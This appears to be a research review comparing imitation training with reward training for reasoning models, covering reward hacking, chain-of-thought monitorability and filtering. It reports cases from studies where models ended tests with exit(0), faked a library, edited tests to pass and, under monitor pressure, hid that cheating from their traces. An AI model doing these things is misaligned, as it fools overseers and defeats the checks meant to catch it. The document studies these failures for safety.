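# Training language models to imitate reasoning traces instead of optimising reward

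## What imitation training and reward training are, and why one might replace the other

Large language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers a question or takes an action. Traces can be long, and training runs typically cut them off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, according to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026).

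Developers use imitation, reward, or a mixture of the two to teach models to reason. In imitation training, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example problems, each with a reasoning trace and an answer, usually written by a stronger model. The stronger model is called the teacher, and the model in training is the student. In reward training, the model makes its own attempts at a problem, a check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

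Imitation alone already works at modest scale. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* cites four curated collections of machine-written traces (Sky-T1, s1K, Bespoke-Stratos and OpenThoughts) as evidence that smaller models can acquire strong reasoning without any reward training of their own. The safety argument for imitation is that reward training can teach a model to exploit flaws in the score, sometimes without leaving any sign in its trace.

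### The two updates, worked on one sum

A teacher might solve 17 × 6 by writing "10 × 6 = 60; 7 × 6 = 42; so the answer is 102". To keep the example short, each of the three pieces counts as a single token.

SFT measures how likely the student was to write exactly this. Say the student would have written the first piece with probability 0.5, the second (given the first) with probability 0.8, and the third with probability 0.9. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities: 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. For a problem x and a solution of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the general formula is

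SFT loss = − Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 … T

where π is the probability that the model gives to the next token. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, derive it in this form. Tokens of the trace and tokens of the answer count alike. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, the loss falls to about 0.18. Nothing in the formula checks that 102 is right, and a teacher's solution that ended in 103 would teach the student 103.

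Reward training has no use for the teacher's solution. The model attempts the problem itself, say four times. One attempt splits 17 into 10 and 7 and reaches 102. Another guesses that the answer is "about 100" and lands on 102 by luck. A third slips and gets 108, and the last adds where it should multiply and gets 23. A program that compares final answers with 102 scores the attempts 1, 1, 0 and 0, which makes this a verifiable reward. The policy-gradient update then moves the model's parameters in the direction

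average over attempts of r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

where r is the reward and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in parameters that would make the attempt y more likely. Attempts that scored 1 become more likely. Attempts that scored 0 contribute nothing.

Trainers usually score each attempt relative to the others in its group. In GRPO, the method that Woodward and colleagues used, the trainer subtracts the group's mean reward (here 0.5) from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (also 0.5). The two correct attempts then carry a weight of +1 and the two wrong ones −1, so the update also makes the wrong attempts less likely. The lucky guess gets as much credit as the sound calculation because the trainer checks only the answer.

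The two updates are more similar than they look. Without some stabilising terms, the half of the GRPO update that reinforces correct attempts is the SFT loss applied to the model's own correct solutions instead of the teacher's. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does the reverse and rewrites SFT as a policy gradient. The "reward" is 1 for the teacher's exact text and 0 for everything else, and each update has an extra weight of 1/π(y | x). In the example, the whole solution has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the weight is about 2.8. For a solution that the student would have written one time in a thousand, the weight is 1,000. SFT therefore pushes the student hardest towards the text it was least likely to write, and it gives no reward to a different solution that is just as correct.

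Wu and colleagues blame this weighting for much of SFT's weakness on unfamiliar problems. They cancel it by multiplying each token's loss by that token's probability. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, by 15.66 points, compared with 2.09 for ordinary SFT. The gap suggests the weighting matters a good deal, though they offer the rewriting only as a theoretical perspective.

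Imitation training resembles reward training, but they differ in a way that matters for safety. In imitation training, the student can lower the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss only by making the given text more likely, whereas a student rewarded for results may find an unintended shortcut to the reward. However, a developer who keeps only the teacher traces that end in a correct answer (outcome filtering) reintroduces a reward for results through the choice of data.

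### What a reader can learn from a trace

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) gives a human example from Hanoi in 1902, when the government paid citizens for each rat's tail they handed in and people began to farm rats. A monitor is a person or model that reads traces and actions to catch reward hacking.

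People often confuse three properties of a trace, and the same researchers give an example that distinguishes them. A model must choose between the résumés of Sally and Tim. It works out that Sally is the better candidate, but recommends Tim because it is biased against women. The monitor has to decide whether the choice was sexist.

- *Faithfulness* is how far the trace reflects the factors that in fact produced the answer. Suppose the model sets out its bias plainly, but in French, and the monitor reads only English. The trace is faithful and the monitor still fails.
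- *Legibility* is how easily a reader can follow the trace. Suppose the trace compares the candidates' years of experience in clear English and never touches on sex. Anyone can follow it, and it leaves out what decided the matter.
- *Monitorability* is how reliably a monitor can infer the property in question from the trace. If the trace records in English that Sally is stronger and that the model does not want to hire a woman, the monitor gets the right answer.

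A bilingual monitor would succeed in the French case, but no monitor could detect the bias from the clean English trace alone. So when one monitor fails and another succeeds on the same traces, the problem is legibility, but when every monitor fails, it is unclear which property is missing.

Baker and colleagues count a trace as faithful with respect to a property if it contains all the information needed to predict that property. The trace need not have caused the answer, since a model might reach the answer in its internal activations and then write an accurate account. Nor must the trace record everything the model computed, which no readable text could do. "Monitorability" in its narrower sense covers what an overseer can tell from the trace, but the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses the term for what an overseer can tell from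 actions, outputs and any other evidence.

### The safety case against reward

The argument for avoiding reward has three steps. Training a model on an imperfect score encourages it to exploit the score's flaws. A readable reasoning trace reveals this exploitation. If training also puts pressure on the trace, the evidence disappears but some of the exploitation remains. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published evidence for each step in March 2025.

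Researchers studied a live training run of a frontier model from the same family as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Its tasks were to add features to code repositories until all the unit tests passed. During training, the model found two tricks that worked in nearly every environment. It could call `exit(0)` to end the program before all the tests had run, or raise an exception that made the testing software skip tests. Both earned full reward, so training reinforced them, and they spread until the researchers patched the bugs. The model also found rarer, more inventive hacks. In one task it decompiled a reference solution left in the files by mistake, and in another it wrote a fake version of the pandas data library to get past the checks.

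Instructions do not reliably prevent this. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these weaknesses, but the models learned to do so anyway.

To measure how much the traces revealed about cheating, Baker's team prompted GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, to detect it. They gave one version of the monitor only the actions and final outputs, and gave another the trace as well. They used simple text searches for the two widespread tricks to get the true labels.

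| Monitor | Share of `exit(0)` hacks caught | Share of test-skipping hacks caught | Both together | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, trace and actions | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trace and actions | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

The trace took GPT-4o from missing two hacks in five to missing one in twenty. The labels cover only hacks that people had already noticed, so the 95% says little about subtler ones, and the last row shows how much depends on the monitor. (GPT-4o-mini often failed to return a verdict at all.)

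*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the leading laboratories, gives two reasons why a model might reveal its cheating in its reasoning trace. The first is that on hard tasks the model may have to write its reasoning down. In a transformer, the standard architecture, information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones only through the tokens the model writes, so a long enough chain of reasoning must go through the trace, which serves as working memory. The second is that on easier tasks the model may still tend to think in words, a habit picked up from human text. This tendency is a weaker guarantee than necessity, and Korbak and colleagues warn that even necessity ensures only that some reasoning appears in the trace, which may not be the part that reveals the cheating.

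Baker's team then tested the effect of adding the monitor to the reward. They trained a weaker model on similar repair tasks and left it able to edit the tests, although the prompt prohibited this. A solution counted as cheating if it passed every test with the model's edits in place but failed at least one after the researchers reversed those edits. The monitor in this experiment was given only the trace.

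When passing the tests was the only reward, the agent cheated more as training went on, and it openly described the cheating in its traces. By halfway through, the monitor caught nearly every case. The researchers then trained another agent that had to pass the tests without setting off the monitor. This agent wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

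OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) includes a trace from each agent. The unpressured agent proposes a function that skips all tests, then adds it. The pressured agent reasons at length about why a counter might hold the wrong value, then replaces the test's assertion with `pass`.

When the researchers let each agent resample up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution, the pressured agent did better early in training, producing more genuine solutions and no more cheating than the other agent. About a quarter of the way through, its undetected cheating rose quickly, while the other agent's stayed low. A developer who could measure cheating accurately could stop training before that rise. Developers usually have no such measure outside environments built to catch cheating, so the team recommended against putting any strong pressure on traces.

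These hacks were very simple, and a monitor that could also see the edits would have caught many of them. A complicated exploit may be much harder to carry out while writing an innocent-looking trace. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce obfuscation (traces that hide misconduct while the misconduct continues), but not how much obfuscation would occur with harder exploits.

### Scoring only the output

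*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, shows that traces can become obfuscated even under the natural remedy of scoring only what comes after them. It identifies two mechanisms. First, the same parameters write the trace and the output, so a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its traces look safe too. Second, the attempt y in the formula includes the trace, and later tokens depend on earlier ones. If an innocent-looking trace makes an innocent-looking output more likely, and that output earns the reward, the policy gradient update reinforces the trace too. The paper offers a mitigation for each mechanism, and together the mitigations gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training.

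An earlier research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025), found that penalising what a small model says in its output can also change its reasoning trace. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model, on text puzzles. In one set-up the model could run commands, and the honest answer never passed because the researchers had added a random number to the target. To score, the model had to tamper with the checking program or read the answer out of it. The researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" only in the output, but it almost vanished from the trace as well, while the model kept reading the answer from a variable of that name. When they instead used a language model to judge whether the output talked about reading the checker, such talk declined in the traces too, though the pass rate was 11 points lower.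 As a remedy, they tried separate models for the trace and the output, which brought the banned phrase back to some degree in five runs out of ten.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the hack needed little or no reasoning, that the experiment used only one task, that the reward came about as close to penalising the thoughts as it could without reading them, and that the task could not be solved honestly. The team accepted these caveats. They added that a run four times as long had suppressed the talk further, and that its pass rate was 87%, compared with an average of 82.6% for the shorter runs. The note is best read as showing that the spillover exists, without estimating its size in a real training run.

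Traces can also stop matching what the model did when nothing in training scores how they look. Golechha and colleagues compared two reward-training runs in which the model learned to hack the reward. The traces became unfaithful in the run with a KL penalty, a term that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, but stayed faithful in the run without it. There was only one run of each kind, so it is far from certain that the penalty caused the difference.

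### Evidence that small amounts of pressure do little

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some graders had accidentally been given access to the models' reasoning traces during reward training of several recent models. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found little sign of damage. Access to the traces made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and a measure of monitorability stayed roughly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the measure unaffected. In several experiments it also deliberately applied pressure to traces, nearly always with more affected samples than any released model had, and the properties it tracked did not change substantially.

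The safety group Redwood Research saw the study before publication. Its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* broadly agrees with the study, and the reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is that the tests could miss a small effect. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. If the model mentioned a power-seeking goal in one in a thousand of those, and the grader marked it down only there, the model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while every measure that OpenAI reported stayed flat. The tests could not rule out that the trace changed the graders' verdict 1% of the time, and frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction of one may exceed nearly all the published experiments on how fast monitorability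 decays. The reviewer put the chance of some such suppression at perhaps 3%.

That reading seems fair. Slight, unintended exposure probably does not ruin a model's traces, but it could still erase a rare and important kind of evidence. Anthropic made the same mistake as OpenAI, exposing traces in 8% of the reward-training episodes for three of its models, according to Redwood.

Reward training can also make traces easier to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that training on verifiable rewards can raise monitorability in its early stages. The gain depended heavily on the data, with diverse problems and instruction-following examples being critical, and it did not track improvement in reasoning. They attribute it mainly to more concentrated outputs and closer attention to the prompt, rather than to greater reliance on the written reasoning.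 Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, directly rewarded traces for carrying information about the model's own output, with no monitor to fool. Monitorability improved in all three models they had to repair. The kind of reward therefore matters as well as the amount of pressure, because rewarding traces for looking innocent affects them differently from rewarding them for being informative.

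Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the UK institute had expected.

### What imitation would change

SFT on curated traces removes the first step of the safety case, because the student has no score to exploit. A developer can also read and screen every trace before training begins. But SFT puts direct pressure on every token of the trace. When only the final answer earns a reward, training shapes the trace only through its usefulness, which is why Korbak and colleagues expect it to contain things that a model would keep out of its outputs. Under SFT, a student may learn to write in the teacher's clear and upright style regardless of what its own computation is doing, which would make its traces legible but not faithful.

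Baker's team said it was unclear how SFT affects monitorability, and suggested that it might introduce less monitorable traces that later reward training then reinforces. Similarly, Redwood Research argues that a student trained to copy an earlier model may inherit whatever that model had learned to leave out. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives these concerns some support. It reports that both reward training and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its own trace, which is an imperfect sign that the trace will be harder to trust. A teacher's traces are model-generated data, though carefully screened traces may have a different effect.

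Imitation therefore replaces a known hazard with a less studied one, which is worth considering only if the student still turns out capable and well behaved. That depends on whether a model that learns from traces performs as well as one that learns from reward, and whether the skills and conduct it copies carry over to tasks unlike those in its training data.

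## Working out how much reward remains in a training recipe

Outcome filtering reintroduces a reward for results, so a recipe that uses only SFT can still depend substantially on reward. An auditor can find out how much by checking who wrote the training texts, what a text had to achieve to stay in the training set, and how its writer learned to write.

For reward hacking, it matters whether the results of attempts, such as a matching answer, passing tests or a judge's approval, decided what the student trained on. The formulas alone are not enough to determine this. Wu and colleagues could rewrite every SFT update as a policy gradient, so by that standard even a model that copies a textbook is earning a reward.

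### Five recipes, from least selection to most

| Recipe | Who writes the traces | What decides which traces the student copies | Do the student's own attempts feed back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written traces | People | Ordinary editorial judgement | No |
| Unfiltered teacher traces | A stronger model | Only the choice of problems | No |
| Outcome-filtered traces | A teacher, or the student itself | A check on the final answer | At most once |
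| Repeated filtering and retraining | The student | The same check, applied afresh each round | Every round |
| Full reward training | The student | A score, which in GRPO also makes failures less likely | Constantly |

All but the last of these can go under the name of SFT. *UFT* (2025), which proposes a way of merging SFT with reward training, notes that SFT methods for reasoning differ mainly in where the traces come from. Some researchers use solutions that people wrote, and others apply outcome filtering to the model's own attempts. (On-policy distillation, in which a teacher corrects the student's own text token by token, feeds back the student's attempts without scoring their results.)

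An earlier form of repeated filtering is expert iteration, in which a slow but strong procedure, such as a search through many possible moves, finds good solutions and a model learns to produce them directly. The improved model then makes the next search stronger. STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) applied this idea to written reasoning. A language model attempts a set of problems, trains on only the traces that reach the right answer, and tries again.

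*Agent Q* (2024), a paper on web-browsing agents, describes this family of methods as building a growing set of traces that a verifier or reward model has approved. It adds that the training objective does nothing to keep the model near its starting point, and that the only constraint is a limit on the number of rounds. The number of rounds is therefore one of the first things an auditor should ask for.

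### Why filtering amounts to reward

Take a problem x and a model that writes attempts at it. Let p_old(y | x) be the probability that the model writes attempt y, and let r(x, y) be 1 if the attempt passes the check and 0 if it fails. The pass rate P(x) is the total probability of the passing attempts:

P(x) = Σ p_old(y | x) × r(x, y), summed over all attempts y

A developer now samples many attempts and throws away the failures. Among the traces that remain, each passing attempt appears in proportion to its old probability, scaled up so that the shares add to one. The SFT loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the proportions in its data, so a student that imitates perfectly ends up with

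p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × r(x, y) / P(x)

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) also describes SFT on rewarded samples as pulling the model towards a distribution proportional to the old probability times the reward. In the earlier example of 17 × 6, two of four attempts reached 102. If all four were equally likely, then under this target the probability of each passing attempt, including the lucky guess, rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and the probability of each failure falls to zero.

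The first training step also matches. When the student starts as the same model that wrote the samples, filtered SFT moves its parameters in the direction

Σ p_new(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x) = (1 / P(x)) × Σ p_old(y | x) × r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The sum on the right is the policy gradient with a 0/1 reward. The filtered SFT gradient on each problem therefore points in the same direction and is 1/P(x) times as large. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves an equivalent result and gives a simple way to see it in a sample. Both methods add up the gradients of the successful attempts. The standard policy gradient then divides by the total number of attempts (four, for 17 × 6), while the filtered version divides by the number of successes (two).

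The factor varies with each problem's pass rate. Keeping the same number of passing traces for each problem gives a weight of 2 to a problem with a 50% pass rate and a weight of 100 to one with a 1% pass rate. If a developer instead makes an equal number of attempts at each problem and pools every passing trace, easy problems make up more of the data and the same constant applies to the whole set. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* presents the version that favours hard problems as a new reward-training method. It needs a one-line change to standard code, and the paper reports that the trained model uses repeated attempts up to 20 times as efficiently as one trained with GRPO. SFT on passing traces can therefore be very close to reinforcement learning.

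The two methods diverge after the first step, as *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) explains. The paper shows that SFT on filtered samples maximises a lower bound on the expected reward (up to a constant). The proof uses the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x, where x is the student's probability for an attempt divided by the original sampler's. While the student still equals the sampler, x is 1 and the two sides are equal. If the student becomes 2.5 times as likely to write the attempt, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is about 1.92. SFT therefore tracks the reward less closely as the student moves further from the sampler.

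In their toy problem, one lever pays out half the time and another always pays out. Suppose the original sampler pulls each equally often. The filtered data then contain twice as many pulls of the better lever, so a perfect imitator pulls it two times in three and improves no further. Reward training would continue until the model always pulled it. If the developer draws new samples from the imitator and filters again, the share rises to four in five, and further rounds bring it as close to one as the developer likes. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* makes the general point that a model trained without negative examples stays near its sampler, which limits its progress until someone samples from it again.

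Qin and Springenberg treat the gap between SFT and optimising reward as a defect, and reduce it by giving more weight to traces that the student model has become more likely to produce during training. This weighted SFT beat ordinary SFT on the same data and scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The improvement came from bringing SFT closer to optimising reward, which matters to anyone who chose SFT to avoid reward.

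### How tampering spreads through a filter

Suppose a coding model can edit the tests for the problems it works on. In 98% of its attempts it works honestly and passes 40% of the time. In the other 2% it tampers with the tests and always passes. Out of 1,000 attempts, 392 honest ones and 20 with tampering pass, so the filter keeps 412 traces. Tampering accounts for 4.9% of these, and a student that copies the set faithfully will tamper in 4.9% of its attempts.

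Each round of filtering and retraining multiplies the odds of tampering (the ratio of tampering to honest attempts) by 100% / 40%, or 2.5. Repeating the process with samples from each new student gives the following results.

| Rounds of filtering | Attempts that tamper | Pass rate the developer sees | Problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 41% | 39% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 43% | 38% |
| 2 | 11.3% | 47% | 35% |
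| 3 | 24.2% | 55% | 30% |
| 4 | 44.4% | 67% | 22% |
| 5 | 66.6% | 80% | 13% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would see it nearly double over the five rounds, even though the share of problems the model solves honestly falls by two-thirds. If the developer had kept every trace, regardless of its result, tampering would have stayed at 2%.

The table assumes that the student exactly reproduces the mix of honest work and tampering in its data, and that honest attempts still pass 40% of the time in every round. Real students only approximate the mix, and they may generalise from a few tampering traces to more tampering or to less. The constant pass rate requires new problems each round, because on the old ones a perfect imitator would write only passing traces and the filter would have nothing left to remove. If training also made the model better at coding, tampering would have less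 of an advantage. At an honest pass rate of 80%, the odds of tampering would rise by a factor of only 1.25 per round, and at 100% they would not rise.

Difficulty therefore matters as much as the number of rounds. Under the formula, a single round can amplify an attempt by at most 1/P(x), which is about 2.4 in the example and far higher on harder problems. If one attempt in a thousand passes honestly and another one in a thousand passes by tampering, a single round of filtering produces a training set in which half the traces tamper. On an impossible problem, every trace that passes has beaten the check without solving the problem, so an auditor can plant a few impossible problems and read whatever passes.

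Some developers restart from the original model in each round, but this does not remove the accumulated pressure if they train it on traces selected in earlier rounds. *CUA-Master* (2026), a recipe for training computer-use agents, restarts to avoid drift in the optimisation and trains each time on the verified traces from all rounds so far. Pooling the traces does dilute the earlier selection. If each round contributed an equal number of traces in the tampering example, the share would reach about 18% after five rounds, compared with 67% without pooling.

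Screening the traces for tampering helps too, but the screen then becomes part of the selection. Suppose 15 of the 20 tampering traces mention the tampering, and a reader removes those but misses the other 5. The training set now contains 392 honest traces and 5 silent tamperers, so tampering falls from 2% of attempts to 1.3%, but silent tampering rises from 0.5% to 1.3%. Its odds still rise 2.5-fold per round, and after five rounds it would make up a third of all attempts, with no sign of it in the traces. Baker and colleagues got the same outcome by putting a monitor into the reward, but here it happens without any reward training. Experiments are needed to measure how much tampering a real filter lets through.

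### Teachers with their own history of reward

A training recipe can pass on the effects of filtering and scoring even if it uses neither. If the teacher is the model from the last row of the table, a student that copies all its traces, good and bad, will tamper in two-thirds of its attempts. The student's own recipe includes almost no selection on outcomes because all of that selection happened during the teacher's training. Reward has shaped this teacher's unfiltered traces more than it has shaped filtered traces from the model in the first row.

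Reasoning traces usually come from models that were themselves trained with reward. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that developers typically get their traces from frontier models or automated pipelines. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI agents that search for and synthesise information, gives GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as examples of teachers whose successful traces are used to train smaller models. Both had been trained with reward. According to Lambert, who teaches a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, even leading models now need synthetic data to reach the frontier. A developer who wanted traces that didn't depend on reward training would have to pay people to write them, or use a teacher trained without reward, which would probably reason less well.

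A training recipe labelled "SFT" can still contain reward. Yu and colleagues list RIFT under data for SFT, although it gives a constant positive reward to correct traces and a constant negative reward to incorrect ones. Other methods on their list replace expert solutions with the model's own correct answers and with answers it rewrote successfully after seeing a reference solution. An auditor has to check what the procedure does with failures, because a method that discards or penalises them is selecting on outcomes, whatever its label.

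### Whether distillation can leave misalignment behind

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* explores whether a developer could use distillation to keep a model's capabilities without its misalignment, since a student does not necessarily inherit everything about its teacher. The developer starts with a powerful model that may have become badly misaligned, perhaps because its reward training involved a lot of reward hacking. They then take a weaker model that is probably not misaligned, such as the base model from before the reward training, and train it to imitate the stronger model's outputs. This recovers most of the capability and costs far less than the reward training did.

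The proposal is appealing largely because it gives the developer control over the data. During the original training, the developer had to use whatever tasks taught the most, and attempts that partly cheated may also have taught useful skills. Reward training would also have kept finding cheats that any filter missed. Once the strong model exists, the developer can choose problems on which it behaves well, train it briefly not to cheat on them, and discard any traces that still cheat. The student then trains on a fixed set of traces, which does not adapt to the filter.

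Redwood also has a more speculative hope. The dangerous case is a coherent schemer, a model that consistently pursues its own goals while pretending to share its developer's. Many different agents could have produced the same harmless-looking traces, and a student that learns to predict those traces might act like a sample from this whole range of agents. On unfamiliar tasks the sampled agents would not all follow the same plan, and some would follow bad plans that a developer could detect. A schemer that the student only predicts would also not control the student's internal computation or how the student generalises from further training. Redwood suggests that a developer might then train the student to imitate humans or a weaker, trustworthy model, and finish with a small amount of reward training to restore its abilities. That last step could bring the scheming back, since the most capable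 behaviour the student can imitate is the schemer's.

Redwood describes several ways the plan could fail. The filter may miss subtle misconduct, such as quiet sabotage in safety research. The traces may carry so much information about the teacher that the student develops much the same internal structure and the same misalignment, even if no single trace contains anything wrong. A student that copies the teacher's habits exactly might also reproduce the teacher's rare failures on new tasks. And if training any sufficiently capable model to perform well tends to produce a schemer, distillation would not remove the cause. Redwood says the last case may be "basically hopeless" and rates techniques based on distillation as mildly to moderately promising overall.

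The argument about control over the data is the stronger of the two because a developer can check at least part of it by reading traces. The hope that the student will be incoherent depends on how neural networks generalise from imitation. Redwood thinks an experiment on this should be possible but offers none. Until someone runs one, a student of a reward-trained teacher deserves as much suspicion as the teacher for any conduct the developer has not screened for.

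Redwood supplies a method for the audit. Because distillation takes little compute, a developer can repeat it with part of the data left out and see whether a worrying behaviour changes. If tampering disappears when the developer removes the coding traces, that is good evidence that it came from those traces. Such evidence would be much harder to get by repeating the original reward training.

### The objection to "no RL" as a safety line

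If filtering can have the same effect as reward, a rule against reinforcement learning may forbid less than it seems to. Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, made this objection in a comment under his 2023 post *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. Another commenter had argued that getting superhuman performance from written reasoning and from breaking tasks into parts would be safer than getting it from reinforcement learning, and that governments could agree to ban it. Christiano replied that a "no RL" line "still leaves you with a lot of reward-hacking", and gave as examples expert iteration, planning against a learned model, and predicting which actions will lead to a high reward.

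Planning can exploit a score without any training. Suppose a program asks a model that has only ever imitated people for 1,000 plans, then carries out the one that a second model rates highest. If three of those plans exploit a weakness in the rating model, the program will probably choose one of them. Likewise, if a program lets the model retry until a check passes, the accepted attempts will have exactly the probabilities p_old × r / P from the filtering formula. An audit of only the training data would miss both problems, which is why Christiano thought that enforcing the line would mean monitoring every use of AI as well as every training run. He was also not convinced that the line would help much against deceptive models.

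He preferred smaller models and process-based reward, in which an overseer judges a proposed action, perhaps after reading a justification for it, without waiting to see its consequences. He believed this was about as safe as imitation and more likely to be competitive, since he expected imitation to impair performance. The other commenter agreed only in part, because if the overseer discusses the action with a large group before judging it, the action already has consequences in that conversation, and a model could learn to aim for them. This commenter also thought changing the objective was more likely to cause trouble than using a larger imitator.

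The tampering example supports Christiano's view of expert iteration. Five rounds of what a developer could truthfully call supervised learning turned tampering from a behaviour seen 2% of the time into the model's usual behaviour. His claim that process-based reward is as safe as imitation is harder to accept as it stands, because an overseer's approval is also a score. Baker and colleagues' agent learned to get past its monitor, though it was also being rewarded for passing tests. A rule limiting selection on outcomes wherever it occurs, including in the teacher's training and in how people run the finished model, would be more useful than "no RL".

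### What developers of open models do

Hardly any major developer relies on imitation alone. The open-weight reasoning models of 2025, whose parameters anyone can download, were commonly trained in three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on curated long traces, the second was training on verifiable rewards, and the third was a broader round of reward training in which learned models scored general conduct. *Deep Research* calls the SFT stage a "cold start", a warm-up that gives the model basic skills before reward training begins.

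DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how tangled the history of a recipe can become. Its developers began with R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason through reward training without any SFT beforehand. They then took four steps:

1. They cleaned up R1-Zero's outputs for readability and used them for SFT.
2. They trained the resulting model with rewards for correct answers and for keeping the trace in one language.
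3. They sampled new traces, filtered them, and used them for another stage of SFT. For reasoning problems, the filter removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.
4. They ran a final stage of reward training, in which the model that scored harmlessness read the trace as well as the answer.

Half of these steps are SFT, but all of them involve reward. The first step trained the model to imitate a reward-trained teacher. The third also used a reward-trained teacher, but added a filter and appears to have restarted from the original base model. It therefore resembles the distillation that Redwood describes, except that its filter screened out untidy text rather than misconduct. The language reward and the harmlessness score both put direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning trace.

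For Qwen3's cold start, Alibaba excluded traces that showed guesswork, contradicted their own final answer or were incomprehensible. This improves the data, but excluding visible guesswork also favours traces in which the model guessed without mentioning it. Zhipu AI trained three separate experts for GLM-4.5, in reasoning, general chat and agent tasks, and distilled them into one model. MiniMax trained M1's traces heavily against a reward model that favoured length. M1 kept learning to exploit this by writing more, so MiniMax had to recalibrate the reward model repeatedly during training. Many of the published accounts omit whether the scoring models could see the traces, which an auditor would need to know.

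SFT still usually comes before reward training. Yu and colleagues, writing in October 2026, describe SFT on long traces as a foundation for reasoning ability, and review methods that adjust it specifically to leave the model more room to explore once reward training starts. Some newer recipes run the two together, using SFT on the problems a model fails and reward training on the ones it solves. *CUA-Master* runs rounds of SFT on verified traces, then adds reward training in live computer environments to try to break through what it calls a "capability plateau". *Agent Q* found that filtering and retraining mostly fell short of standard reinforcement learning. Developers who add a reward stage after imitation evidently expect it to improve performance beyond what imitation alone would achieve.

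## What task performance to expect compared with reward training

On a small or medium-sized model, imitation alone can match or beat reward training if a stronger model supplies the traces. The best-known evidence is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which compares two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek gave one version more than 10,000 steps of reward training on mathematics, code and science problems. The other received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 800,000 examples generated by DeepSeek-R1.

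| Test | Large-scale reward training | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The result still depended on reward training. The SFT version learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model (671 billion parameters) that gained much of its reasoning ability through reward training. It fell short of DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on AIME 2024.

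Reward training also seems to need a capable model to start from. DeepSeek's early attempts on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Reward training raised the 671-billion-parameter base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% without any traces to imitate.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for models built on the same Qwen2.5-32B base. DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, a stronger reward-trained version from another group, beats a distilled one on a set of mathematics tests (GSM8K, Minerva and MATH-500) that are mostly easier than AIME. Still, the size of DeepSeek's gap, and perhaps its direction, depends on how well each model is trained.

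### A thousand traces or a million

Two collections from early 2025, s1 and LIMO, each contain only about 1,000 carefully selected, challenging problems with traces. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) reports that training on s1's traces raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% with a technique that controls how long the model thinks. That is a large gain from 1,000 examples, though AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

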